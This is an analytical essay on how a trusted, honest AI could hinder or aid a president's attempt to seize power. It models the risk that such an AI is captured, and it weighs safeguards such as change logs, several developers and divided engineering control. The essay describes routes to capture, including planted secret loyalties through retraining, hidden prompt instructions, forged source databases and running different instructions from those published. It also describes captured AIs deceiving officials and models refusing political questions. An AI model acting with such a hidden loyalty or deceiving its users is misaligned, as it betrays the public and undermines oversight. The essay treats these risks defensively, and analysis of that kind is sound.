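This kind of capture works only if people respect the body judging the AI. If the president's opponents see that he has filled it with allies, its condemnation may make them trust the AI more. But a company can't ignore the body so easily if the body can fine it or close the service, and that pressure may lead the company to alter the model or have it refuse to answer. An AI that declines to discuss the decree hasn't lied, but it is no longer an obstacle to the president.

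### American and Chinese rules on what AI may say

The United States and China have both made rules about what AI systems should say, though neither has set up the exact bodies that Evans and colleagues described. President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023.

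| | American order | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| Where they apply | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| What they require | Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", avoid content that threatens the state or the socialist system, and take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable |
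| Stated purpose | To avoid buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" | To encourage the healthy development of AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights |
| What a company risks | Losing the contract and paying the cost of removing its model | Orders to correct the problem, or suspension of the service |

The American order is much narrower. It lets companies sell other models to everyone else, and it allows ideological judgements that a user asks for or can easily see. Companies can comply partly by disclosing a model's instructions, which might help outsiders notice tampering.

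Critics of the order object that it lets the government decide what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour, but names no conservative equivalent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the order would push companies to make their models fit the government's views. Because maintaining separate versions of a model costs money, a company might make the same changes to the version the public uses. In the election story, an official could decide that an AI was partisan for telling people that the president had lost.

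Officials can apply this sort of pressure without a new truth standard. In the same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested the companies might have broken consumer protection law. Such a ranking is largely opinion, but he treated it as possible deception.

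The Chinese rules control much more of what the public can learn. Companies whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and ensure it refuses at least 95% of them. They also need 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in this second set. This discourages companies from avoiding politics altogether. Critics mainly object that the rules extend state censorship to AI and put a government's political values ahead of accuracy. The rules also fail the test that Evans and colleagues suggested, since a model can't make a forbidden opinion acceptable by adding a caveat.

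Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the time, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3% of the time. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, so its finding needs more independent support than Pan and Xu's.

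These comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from the rules. A model trained on censored Chinese text might give similar answers even if no regulator tested it. The effect of the American order is even harder to isolate, because companies changed their models for many other reasons at the same time. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less political bias than their predecessors, but the company measured this itself, and the result doesn't show that the order caused the change.

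## How would an honest, trusted AI hinder a seizure of power?

Suppose nobody manages to alter the AI in the election story, forge its answers or turn an official body against it. The president signs his decree anyway, and millions of people ask the AI about it. The AI could hinder him in four ways: by contradicting his story, by helping his opponents act together, by refusing to lie for him, and by warning people about deceptive messages. Nobody has tested any of these four ways in a real coup, and the closest measured precedent comes from Russian television.

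### Contradicting the president's story

An honest AI can tell the police chief within a minute that the count was sound and the decree has no legal basis, whereas the supreme court might need days. The AI can also show him the court judgments on the count and the relevant article of the constitution, which he can cite if he doesn't want to tell his superiors that he disobeyed them because of a chatbot.

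The tools that Forethought has sketched would also reach people who never ask an AI. AI systems would write short notes adding context to misleading posts and predict which notes readers would find helpful, so a note could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought roughly estimates that checking a tweet with a high-quality model would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. But a note that called the decree unlawful might never appear, because the design shows only notes that a large consensus of readers would find helpful, and the president's supporters might reject it.

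The tool for tracking public figures would collect a politician's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score them against primary sources and later events. If the president had also alleged fraud after two earlier elections and the courts had dismissed both complaints, readers would see that record next to his new claim. This might do more good before the crisis than during it. A politician who expects voters to see his record risks losing credibility with each false claim, so he may never build a following ready to believe that an election was stolen.

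### Helping opponents act together

The police chief also wants to know what the other chiefs will do. Evans and colleagues note that some benefits of truthful AI may depend on common knowledge that it is truthful. If the chief knows that nearly all his colleagues use and trust the same AI, he can work out what they have heard without phoning them. He can also ask the AI what it would tell a chief in another province, and an honest AI will answer as accurately as it can predict its own behaviour.

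An invented example shows how much this depends on how many people use the AI. Suppose each of ten provincial chiefs will refuse to enforce the decree only if he expects at least five of the other nine to refuse. He assumes that any chief who has heard the honest answer will refuse and that the rest will obey. If he thinks each colleague has a 30% chance of having heard it, independently of the others, there is about a 10% chance that at least five have. If he thinks each has an 80% chance, that rises to about 98%. So the chiefs could go from almost certain obedience to almost certain refusal with no change in how brave they are.

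Evans and colleagues also suggest that truthful AI could act as a trusted third party, brokering deals and later confirming that people kept their promises. They don't discuss coups, but such an AI could help the chiefs refuse together, so that none of them had to go first. Each could privately tell the AI that he would refuse if five others did, and the AI would announce the refusals only once enough chiefs had agreed.

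The AI would then hold a list of disloyal officials that the president would want to see. According to Evans and colleagues, a truthful AI can keep secrets without lying by declining to comment, provided it declines every such question so that a refusal reveals nothing. That wouldn't protect the chiefs from someone who broke into the company's records.

### Refusing to lie

If a president issues an unlawful decree, an honest AI won't tell officials that it is lawful, whoever asks it to. Evans and colleagues describe a truthful AI as "hobbled" when someone wants to use it to deceive people, because it can't lie. The president therefore has to use another AI or human spokesmen, and officials have less reason to believe either.

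This protection is limited because honesty restricts only what the AI asserts in its own voice. Evans and colleagues would let it write fiction as long as it made clear that the story was fiction. An aide could ask for a rousing speech by an invented president who has uncovered electoral fraud, change the names, and give it to the real president. An AI that also tries not to create false beliefs would refuse if it recognised the plan, but the aide has good reason to hide it. The president therefore couldn't use the AI's reputation to support the claim, but could probably still use the AI to produce most of the propaganda.

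### Warning people about deceptive messages

If people could easily check whether an AI met a truthfulness standard, using one that didn't would itself look suspicious. Evans and colleagues suggest that a personal assistant could flag or filter messages from uncertified systems, so its user wouldn't have to judge them. In the election story, the police chief might receive a message, apparently from the interior ministry, claiming that nine provinces are already enforcing the decree. His assistant could warn him that an uncertified AI wrote it, or that none of the nine provinces has announced this.

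An aide who typed the message himself would avoid the first warning. Forethought's "rhetoric highlighting" would check the content instead, by breaking a text into separate claims, fetching the sources it cites, and marking insinuation, selective quotation and misused evidence. It might catch a message that mentions the forty complaints about the count but not their dismissal. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading this closely would cost at least $1 at late-2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. That is too expensive for most people to use on everything they read, but a police force could afford it for its orders.

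An assistant that filters a president's messages is riskier than one that only flags them, because an ally who gained control of the filter could hide messages and keep the truth from the president without lying.

### Which of these need wide trust?

| How the AI hinders the president | Whose trust it needs | What happens if few people trust the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts his story | The officials and voters he has to convince | Those few learn the truth, and most people don't |
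| It helps his opponents act together | Most of those who would have to act, and each must know that the others trust it | Very little |
| It refuses to lie for him | Nobody's | He still can't use it to lie, though its word was worth less to him anyway |
| It warns people about deceptive messages | Only that of each person who uses it | Those who use it are still protected |

An AI that refuses to lie can hinder the president even if the public doesn't trust it, but the refusal does little good if the president can switch to a different AI. This may be why Evans and colleagues list reduced malicious misuse among the benefits that require truthful AI to be widespread. They also include better democratic decisions, because citizens learn about politics from many sources.

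The protections in the last two rows make the AI much less of a target than those in the first two. Even if few people believe an AI, it can still warn its own users and refuse to lie for the president, but he would gain little from capturing it. He would most want to exploit the benefits in the first two rows, which grow as more people trust the AI.

### What an independent channel did to the Russian vote

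Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, measured how access to NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, affected Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV. Chance largely determined which places got the signal, once the researchers had allowed for measurable differences between them, so they could compare the results in places with and without NTV much as in an experiment.

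NTV lowered the vote share of the government party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. This was a very large effect, given that Unity won only about 23% nationally. It suggests that one widely available source outside the government's control can change many people's decisions, even when other channels carry the official line.

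NTV also lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Perhaps some viewers lost faith in politics instead of switching to the opposition. An AI that told people the president was trying to steal the election might likewise lead some of them to protest and convince others that protesting was pointless.

The result applies only partly to an honest AI, because it measures the effect of a channel's independence from the government rather than its honesty. NTV belonged to a businessman, Vladimir Gusinsky, and its slant may have moved voters as much as its accuracy. Voting in secret also takes much less courage than disobeying a decree. And Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months later despite NTV.

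### How the government's allies took NTV over

NTV kept criticising the government under Putin, particularly over the war in Chechnya. In June 2000, prosecutors arrested Gusinsky on fraud charges and held him in a Moscow prison for three days. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the acting press minister then offered to drop the charges if Gusinsky sold Media-Most, the company that owned NTV, to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom at a price Gazprom would choose.

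Gusinsky signed an agreement in July. An annex, which the minister also signed, made the deal conditional on dropping the prosecution and on an end to public statements that would discredit state institutions. Prosecutors closed the case six days later, and Gusinsky left for Spain. Media-Most then refused to honour the deal, arguing that Gusinsky had signed it under duress, and prosecutors opened a new case against him. The court accepted that there had been reasonable grounds to suspect him of fraud but found strong signs that the authorities had also used the prosecution to intimidate him.

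Gazprom, Media-Most's main creditor, kept pursuing the company through Russia's courts, which the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) described as politicised in *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004). Gazprom-appointed managers physically took over NTV on 14 April 2001. At about 3:30 a.m., new security guards replaced the old ones, with orders to admit only employees on a list, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Gazprom appointed managers take over NTV*. At 8:06 a.m. the broadcast cut out while the presenter Andrei Norkin was explaining what had happened, Charlton (2001) reported in *New Managers Take Over Russia's NTV*. More than 40 people resigned, including ten journalists and five presenters, according to CPJ's *Gazprom occupies NTV headquarters* (2001).

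By 10 a.m., NTV was on the air again. PBS's *The Kremlin vs NTV* notes that it had the same studios and logo, but its journalists were loyal to Gazprom and its main story was the Easter celebrations. Nieman Reports found that in the following weeks its news was much the same as before, except that it had toned down its criticism over Chechnya. Someone trying to seize power who captured an AI would likewise want it to seem much the same as before but be less critical of them.

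Many of the journalists who left went to a smaller channel, TV-6. The government soon shut it down, and the next channel they joined, TVS, was later shut down too, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States. Putin called the NTV affair a business dispute. Media-Most did owe money, but that doesn't explain why a minister was offering to drop criminal charges. Nobody in the Kremlin can have known the 8.9-point figure, which came out a decade later, but anyone could see how many people watched NTV.

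The NTV case supports both sides of the argument about AI, because the channel's reach weakened the government at the polls and also gave the government a reason to want control of it. But the capture of an AI would probably be harder to notice than the capture of a channel. NTV's viewers saw familiar presenters disappear, and the staff who resigned could explain why, whereas an AI could be captured without any change in its tone or appearance.

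Distance might protect a foreign AI company better than it protected NTV. A Spanish court refused to extradite Gusinsky to Russia ten days before the takeover, but the ruling couldn't protect the station because its studios were in Moscow.

### Force, disbelief and blackouts

NTV's journalists knew what Gazprom was doing and refused to recognise the new managers, but the guards took the building anyway. An honest AI would be just as powerless against soldiers who had already decided to obey, and it would have no effect on an automated army. It could make a difference earlier, while officers are still deciding whether to obey. Even a few days' hesitation could be enough, because it would give the courts time to rule and other officials time to refuse in public.

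People also may not ask the AI. Pew's survey showed that hardly any Americans turn to a chatbot first for breaking news. Notes and assistants would partly solve this, since they reach people who are reading about something else. The honest AI can also stop the president without reaching or convincing most of the public, if it convinces the few dozen officials whose signatures or officers he needs.

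Some of those officials won't want to hear that the man they voted for is breaking the law. Evans and colleagues expect powerful groups to attack the legitimacy of truthful AI when it deals with controversial subjects. They point out that it could avoid those subjects and still be useful, for instance in medical research, but in the election story it would then have to say nothing about the decree. A better hope is that officials who don't want to believe the AI will be at least partly persuaded by it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who had to use a chatbot from the other political side still mostly moved towards its verdicts.

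The president could also block the AI, but a blackout wouldn't stop the models that run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Such a model would have no information about the count. It could still explain whether the constitution allows a president to postpone a handover, because the constitution was in its training data long before the election. A blackout therefore hides facts about events better than facts about the law. The blackout might also alarm people, which may be one reason NTV's new managers had the channel back on the air within two hours.

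### Honest mistakes

The AI might be wrong, and Evans and colleagues accept that trust can make rare errors more harmful, since people will rely on a trusted AI for bigger decisions. They think regular small harms from untruthful AI could still add up to more harm overall. They recommend extra checks when the stakes are high, but a police chief with an hour to decide may not have time for them.

If everyone relies on one AI, they also share its mistakes. Suppose ten chiefs each consult a different lawyer, and each lawyer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about the decree. The chance that more than half the lawyers are wrong is about one in 7,000. If the chiefs all ask one equally accurate AI, there is a 10% chance that they all get the wrong answer. Getting the same answer helps them act together, but it could also lead them all to enforce an unlawful decree or disobey a lawful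 one.

An honest AI can reduce this danger by saying how sure it is. Its estimates are calibrated if about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance of being true turn out to be true. In the first hours of a crisis, it might tell the chief that the count was probably sound, though it has seen only two reports, and that the decree almost certainly has no legal basis. That would give him a reason to wait. But he may have wanted permission to act, and if he is impatient, he might go back to the television.

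### Forged evidence

An honest AI can also be wrong because someone has deceived it. It knows only what is in its training data, what it finds when it searches, and what people show it. The president's ally could change the figures in the electoral commission's database, as in the earlier example, or publish dozens of false reports for the AI to find. He could also take the commission's website offline, so that only his own accounts were left.

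Forging the records an AI uses may suit a usurper better than capturing the AI, because he needs no accomplice at the company and the forgeries would mislead every other AI that used them. The chief could ask three rival chatbots and get the same false answer from each, so having several independent companies offers little protection if their AIs all use the same database.

Forgery is more open to checking than capture is, because the forged evidence is public. Forethought's tool for tracing claims would rate each source and detect reports that only cite one another. It might show that thirty articles about fraud in a distant district all rest on a single anonymous document. The tool wouldn't expose a database that the ally had altered at its source. To detect that, someone would need to compare the database's figures with independent records, such as the paper tallies that both parties'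 observers signed.

An honest AI will also change its answer when it gets better evidence. If a poll worker shows it a photograph of the signed tally, it should at least report that the two sets of figures conflict, whereas a captured AI would keep defending the false ones. But one person's photograph changes the AI's answer in only one conversation, and the president's ally can forge photographs too. The AI can correct itself for everyone only if journalists, observers or officials publish what they know where it can find it, as Factnameh did after the strike on the school in Minab. If the president has silenced all of them, an honest AI may have only his version to repeat.

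## How likely must capture be before the trust does more harm than good?

A trusted AI makes the president's seizure of power less likely to succeed if it is honest, and more likely if it has been captured. Whether the trust is worth having depends on the size of each effect and on how likely capture is. Nobody has measured any of these, so the model below uses invented numbers, only as an illustration.

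### A break-even point

Suppose that the president's plan has a 40% chance of success if there is no AI that people trust. If they trust an honest AI, his chance falls to 30%. If they trust a captured one, it rises to 70%. Call the protection from an honest AI D, which is 10 percentage points here, and the added harm from a captured one L, which is 30. Let q be the chance that someone has captured the AI by the time the crisis comes. On average, the trust is then worth

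(1 − q) × D − q × L

This is positive when q is below D / (D + L), which is 10 / 40, or 25%. The break-even point would be 50% if D and L were equal, and 10% if L were nine times D.

The result doesn't depend on how bad a successful coup would be. A coup that an honest AI prevents would have done as much damage as one that a captured AI makes possible, so greater severity raises the benefit and the harm of public trust by the same proportion.

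The rarity of coups cancels out in the same way, but only if the AI doesn't affect how often people attempt them. A president who controls a trusted AI might attempt a coup he would otherwise have thought hopeless. Suppose losing presidents attempt a coup after 10 of every 100 elections, and controlling the AI raises this to 30. They would succeed 4 times with no trusted AI, 3 times against an honest one and 21 times with a captured one. The break-even point would drop from 25% to about 6%. If an honest AI also deterred half of the original 10 attempts, the break-even point would be about 13%.

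The model leaves out the everyday help people get from the AI, such as with tax returns, which would count in favour of the trust.

### When trust attracts attackers

People's trust is what makes the AI worth capturing, so q should rise as trust does. Let t be the share of people who trust the AI, from 0 to 1, and let q = k × t, where k is the chance of capture if everyone trusts it. If the protection and the harm also grow in proportion to t, the trust is worth

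t × [D − k × t × (D + L)]

The table sets D at 1 and L at 3, as in the example, and compares an AI that is easy to capture (k = 0.5) with one that is hard to capture (k = 0.1).

| Share of people who trust the AI | Chance of capture, easy target | Value of the trust, easy target | Chance of capture, hard target | Value of the trust, hard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 2.5% | 0.225 |
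| 0.50 | 25% | 0 | 5% | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | −0.375 | 7.5% | 0.525 |
| 1.00 | 50% | −1 | 10% | 0.60 |

Trust in the easy target is most valuable when a quarter of people trust it. The benefit is gone once half do, and beyond that point trust does more harm than good. With the hard target, the value keeps rising until everyone trusts the AI, as it does whenever k is below 0.125. If k is between 0.125 and 0.25, universal trust is better than none, but somewhat less trust would be better still.

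The best level of trust is well below the level at which harm equals benefit, because each new person who trusts the AI makes capture more likely for everyone who already trusted it. So trust in an AI could do more good than harm and still be higher than it should be.

Nobody can set the level of public trust directly, and judging by the model, doing so would gain little. The easy target is worth at most 0.125 at any level of trust. Making the same AI a hard target turns universal trust from the worst option into the best, so safeguards that lower k matter far more than advice to trust AI less.

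### What the result depends on

The benefits of trust may not grow in proportion to it. In the earlier example of the ten provincial chiefs, a joint refusal was unlikely when few had heard the honest answer and almost certain when most had. If only a third of officials trust an honest AI, it might therefore provide much less than a third of the full protection.

Suppose protection grows with the square of trust, so that half the trust gives a quarter of the protection, while harm still grows in proportion to trust. Trust in the easy target then does more harm than good at every level, and full trust in the hard target is still best. The harm could plausibly grow with the square of trust too, because a captured AI could tell every chief that the others are obeying. If it does, the best level of trust in the easy target rises from a quarter to a third, and the break-even level stays at a half.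 In both cases, k matters as much as before.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the chance of capture keeps rising with trust. A usurper might want the AI as soon as a tenth of officials rely on it, in which case further trust would add little to his motive. A more popular AI may also have better security and more people checking its answers. If the chance of capture were 20% at every level of trust, full trust would be best.

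The most important assumption is that nobody notices the capture. If there is an even chance that people discover it before the police chief acts, and they then ignore the AI, the average harm from capture falls by half and the break-even point rises from 25% to 40%. With a 90% chance of discovery in time, it rises to 77%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly people discover the capture. People noticed the clumsy changes to Grok within hours, but Anthropic took more than a month to reverse one of its own changes to Claude Code.

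Discovery may also do harm, though. Once people know that someone captured one AI, the president can more plausibly claim that his opponents have captured another, and some people will stop believing honest AIs.

### What would happen without a trusted AI?

D and L both depend on the president's chance of success without a trusted AI, which was 40% in the example. If it were 50%, D and L would both be 20 points and the break-even point would double to 50%, even though neither AI had changed.

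A usurper's chance of success without a trusted AI may be higher than it first appears, because the public still trusts something else that he can target. Montesinos bought Peru's television channels, and Gazprom's managers took over NTV. Some of the harm attributed to a captured AI in the model would therefore have happened anyway through a captured broadcaster.

In a solid democracy, the same reasoning works against the trust. If the president has only a 5% chance of seizing power without a trusted AI, an honest one can lower that chance by at most 5 points, while a captured one could raise it by many more. Suppose an honest AI would lower it to 3% and a captured one would raise it to 25%. The break-even probability of capture is then 2 / 22, or about 9%. Capture may well be harder in such a country, but the potential benefit of the trust is also smaller.

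A trusted AI may also weaken the other sources that people would need if it failed. If people stop paying for newspapers because the AI answers their questions, a police chief who discovers that the AI is lying will have fewer other sources to check. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* points out that if people mostly learn about the world through AI systems, those systems become a powerful new way to influence what people believe, because influencing many AI systems at once is easier than influencing many people or organisations.

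### The liar's dividend

Someone seizing power can also exploit distrust. When people know that evidence can be faked, a liar can dismiss true evidence against him, and some people will believe him. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend." In the election story, the president could say that the signed tallies are forgeries and that the footage of orderly counting is AI-generated.

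*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether to believe someone who denies that a recording is genuine as a matter of inference, so the denial becomes more believable as people think fakes are more common. Suppose that detection software catches 80% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If a tenth of recordings are fake, one that the software doesn't flag has about a 2% chance of being fake. If half are fake, the chance is about 17%, which makes a liar's claim that a genuine recording is fake much more plausible.

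The best evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of real, embarrassing remarks by one of four politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation, and others saw no response.

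The false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations among people who had read about the remarks. In the first experiment, opposition to him fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even people from the other party became more supportive. Among people who had watched the remarks on video, the claim made no significant difference in three of four comparisons.

There is weaker evidence that the claim worked by making people doubt the story. In one experiment, the share who believed that the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to about 36%, but earlier experiments, which asked less precise questions, found no significant change. The false claim raised support slightly more than a plain denial did, but the difference could be due to chance, so the president might gain about as much by simply saying that he won. A single false claim didn't lower people's trust in the media.

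Video may now give less protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people a video of a politician in one of two potentially scandalous incidents, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. People who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership higher than those who saw the apology, partly because more of them thought the video was fake. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because an apology might itself make a politician look weak.

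False or mistaken claims that a video is fake have already played a part in crises. Schiff and colleagues mention Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup. The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* cites a March 2026 *New York Times* article about similar doubts during the war in Iran, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video.

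An honest AI that people trust could reduce this dividend. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a short summary of the American research, mentions another experiment in which fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gains. If an AI's fact-checks work equally well, a world without a trusted AI is better for the president than it looks, which raises D. A captured AI would instead falsely confirm that the genuine tallies were forged.

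### Justified trust

Evans and colleagues want people to trust AI because it is trustworthy. Their best argument is that if officials can't rely on what AI systems tell them, they have to check every important statement, which takes a lot of work when the data is hard to find or the reasoning is hard to follow. They think truthfulness standards would cost money to set up but would then let people rely on most statements without checking them. They doubt that competition between companies would achieve this by itself, partly because customers can't detect every falsehood and partly because many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers.

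A usurper, however, would look for the statements that people don't check. Evans and colleagues recognise that a speaker could be extremely accurate to win trust and then tell one lie when the stakes are high. That lie would barely change the speaker's average accuracy score. The extra checks they recommend for high-stakes decisions would make the police chief harder to fool, but would also delay the help he gets from an honest AI.

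### Trust lock-in

Forethought worries that people could keep trusting an AI that gained their trust early, even after better ones appear. People adopt tools they trust, and they also come to trust tools that many others have adopted.

Lock-in makes capture more dangerous because the chance that the AI has been captured grows every year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone captures the AI. If people always discover and reverse a capture within a year, the chance that a captor controls the AI when a crisis comes stays at about 2%. If they never do, that chance passes 25% in the fifteenth year and reaches 33% in the twentieth.

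When a source becomes unreliable, people sometimes correct the problem by losing trust in it and finding other ways to check facts. Anyone distorting the truth also needs accomplices, who may refuse. Forethought accepts that these corrections have worked in the past but fears that AI will weaken them by doing the accomplices' work and by changing what people believe faster than institutions can adapt.

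Careful developers may still have good reason to build trusted tools. Forethought argues that some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway, and that it could be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left that place to others. The baseline is then a world that trusts some other AI. Suppose that, if nobody builds a well-protected AI, everyone will trust one with a 40% chance of capture. With D at 1 and L at 3, that trust is worth −0.6. Trust in a better-protected AI with a 30% chance of capture would be worth −0.2, which is worse than having no trusted AI but better than the only other option available.

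The argument depends on the claim that people will trust some AI regardless. The surveys described earlier cast some doubt on that claim, since only a fifth of people trust news from chatbots. The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to be first. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* sets a more modest aim, that people trust AI-produced information neither too little nor too much.

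### Objections to relying on one AI

Some critics would object to the police chief's habit even if nobody could capture his AI. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, call the problem "epistemic centralization". A search engine gives people a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot finds, weighs and combines the sources itself and returns one answer. People may feel they understand the subject because they have read an explanation, yet be unable to check how the AI arrived at it. They also tend to accept confident automated advice too readily, especially when short of time.

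If that is right, years of good answers could leave the chief less able to recognise a bad one. An honest AI would then make a later capture harder to notice, which matters because the chance of discovery had a very large effect on the break-even point. The paper offers no new experiments and its theory still needs direct testing, so the size of any decline in the chief's judgement is unknown.

Gutoreva and colleagues don't want people to reject AI, but they say that trust in it needs structure. They think the AI should show where its claims come from when it can, say how uncertain it is, make sources easy to compare, and prompt people to check when the stakes are high. This is difficult in practice because hardly anyone now clicks through to a chatbot's sources.

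Less depends on the police chief when trust is spread over several AIs. In the model, trust is worth −1 if everyone trusts a single AI that is easy to capture. Suppose instead that five unconnected AIs each have the trust of a fifth of the public. Each is a less tempting target, with a 10% chance of capture, and the trust in all five is worth 0.6 in total. There is a 41% chance that someone captures at least one of them, but the other four would probably still be honest.

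That figure is probably too generous, because it assumes that five AIs protect people as well as one that everybody shares. A chief who knows that his colleagues use other AIs can't be sure what those AIs have told them. If he will refuse only when he expects his colleagues to refuse, four honest AIs will help him only if they all give the same answer and he knows that they do.

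## Which safeguards make the trust harder to capture?

A safeguard can make capture rarer, or it can reduce the harm by helping people discover it before officials, such as a police chief, enforce a decree from those seizing power. Researchers have proposed safeguards of both kinds, but nobody is known to have tested one against a real attempt to take over a trusted AI in a political crisis. Most of the evidence comes from related research, such as studies of how often different models make the same mistakes.

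### Several AIs from different companies

If people rely on several AIs, the president's ally is less likely to capture them all, and a partial capture does less harm because the AIs he misses can contradict the rest. Forethought adds that rival developers' systems could monitor each other where the stakes are high, as long as no developer is far ahead of the rest.

However, separate companies' models are less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice tests with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them in different ways. The AIs that most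 deserve people's trust may therefore also be the most likely to share mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

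The police chief's question is partly about law, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested models on that sort of question. Models that got an answer wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but no one could tell from the votes which model that was. A chief who followed the majority of 15 AIs on the decree could therefore do worse than if he had asked a single good one.

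Someone who wants to check one AI against another should probably pick two that are dissimilar, because similar models fail together more often. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models and measured how much structure each pair's writing had in common by testing how well a computer could compress samples of it together. Models may agree on a wrong answer just because it is tempting, so the study used the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was and adjusted for it. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the most possible, pairs whose writing was most alike averaged 0.167. Pairs whose writing was least alike averaged 0.086, which is still more shared failure than chance would predict.

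All these studies measured unintended errors, which differ from a planted lie. If the ally makes one AI call the count fraudulent, nothing causes the other AIs to make the same false claim. Their similarity even helps, because when AIs usually agree, one that disagrees is easy to notice. Similarity does more damage if the president forges the evidence instead, since models that weigh sources in similar ways will tend to accept the same forgery.

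A captured AI is harder to detect when honest AIs often disagree. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ally has captured the chief's usual AI, and that a captured AI would contradict an honest rival 90% of the time. If honest AIs contradict each other on 14% of questions, roughly as Grok and Perplexity did when they rated the same posts, a contradiction raises the chance of capture to only about 25%. If the rate were 2%, a contradiction would raise the chance to about 70%. The chief can get a clearer warning by asking narrow questions, because honest AIs should disagree less about whether a court has rejected a complaint than about whether a post is misleading.

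One government can also coerce several companies at once. If five AIs each have an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that all five are captured is one in 100,000. A 1% chance that a government coerces all five companies together would make that outcome about a thousand times more likely. Forethought noted in 2025 that all the developers of the most advanced AI were in the United States, and it suggests supporting development in several countries. The president would find it harder to coerce a foreign developer, but could more easily dismiss its AI as foreign propaganda.

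### Public records of changes

A company could publish its chatbot's standing instructions, along with a dated log of every change to them and every retraining. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes public logs of significant model updates, as well as credentials that state an AI's developer, model version and main training data. Forethought wants companies to publish their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and to report how well their models follow them.

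Publishing an AI's instructions, along with a log of changes, mainly guards against the quickest route to capture, which is adding a new instruction. Users caught the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Trump because they could read the prompt. In the election story, a log would show that someone had added an instruction about emergency decrees a week before the vote. A newspaper that noticed a strange answer could check whether the company had changed anything that day. Publication might deter a few people, but its main effect is to help others notice tampering sooner.

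A company's leaders can defeat the log by publishing one set of instructions and using another, since outsiders can't easily check which set is running. Defeating it is harder for a rogue employee or an intruder, because the public can see any change they record, and the company's own staff can find an unrecorded change by comparing the log with the running system.

Readers also learn little about retraining from a log. The entry "We trained the model on new data" could describe almost every update, including one that gave the model a secret loyalty. And if a company updates its AI every week, another update in election week won't look suspicious. The company could promise to make no changes near an election except announced repairs, so that anything else would stand out. That would protect people from last-minute tampering but not from a loyalty that someone added a year earlier.

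Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires some disclosure. Under the engrossed bill, the text before final passage, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" version of a very large model. The report includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include the chatbot's standing instructions. Large developers also set their own criteria for a substantial modification, so someone could add a line about the president's decree without triggering a report.

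### Divided control inside the company

Forethought recommends separating duties, so that different teams control different stages of a model's development, and having several people review all the code. Suppose the president's ally has a 20% chance of bribing or frightening any one engineer into helping him. If he approaches an engineer who can change the AI alone, his chance of success is 20%. If the change needs approval from three particular engineers on different teams, and each decides independently, his chance falls to 0.8%.

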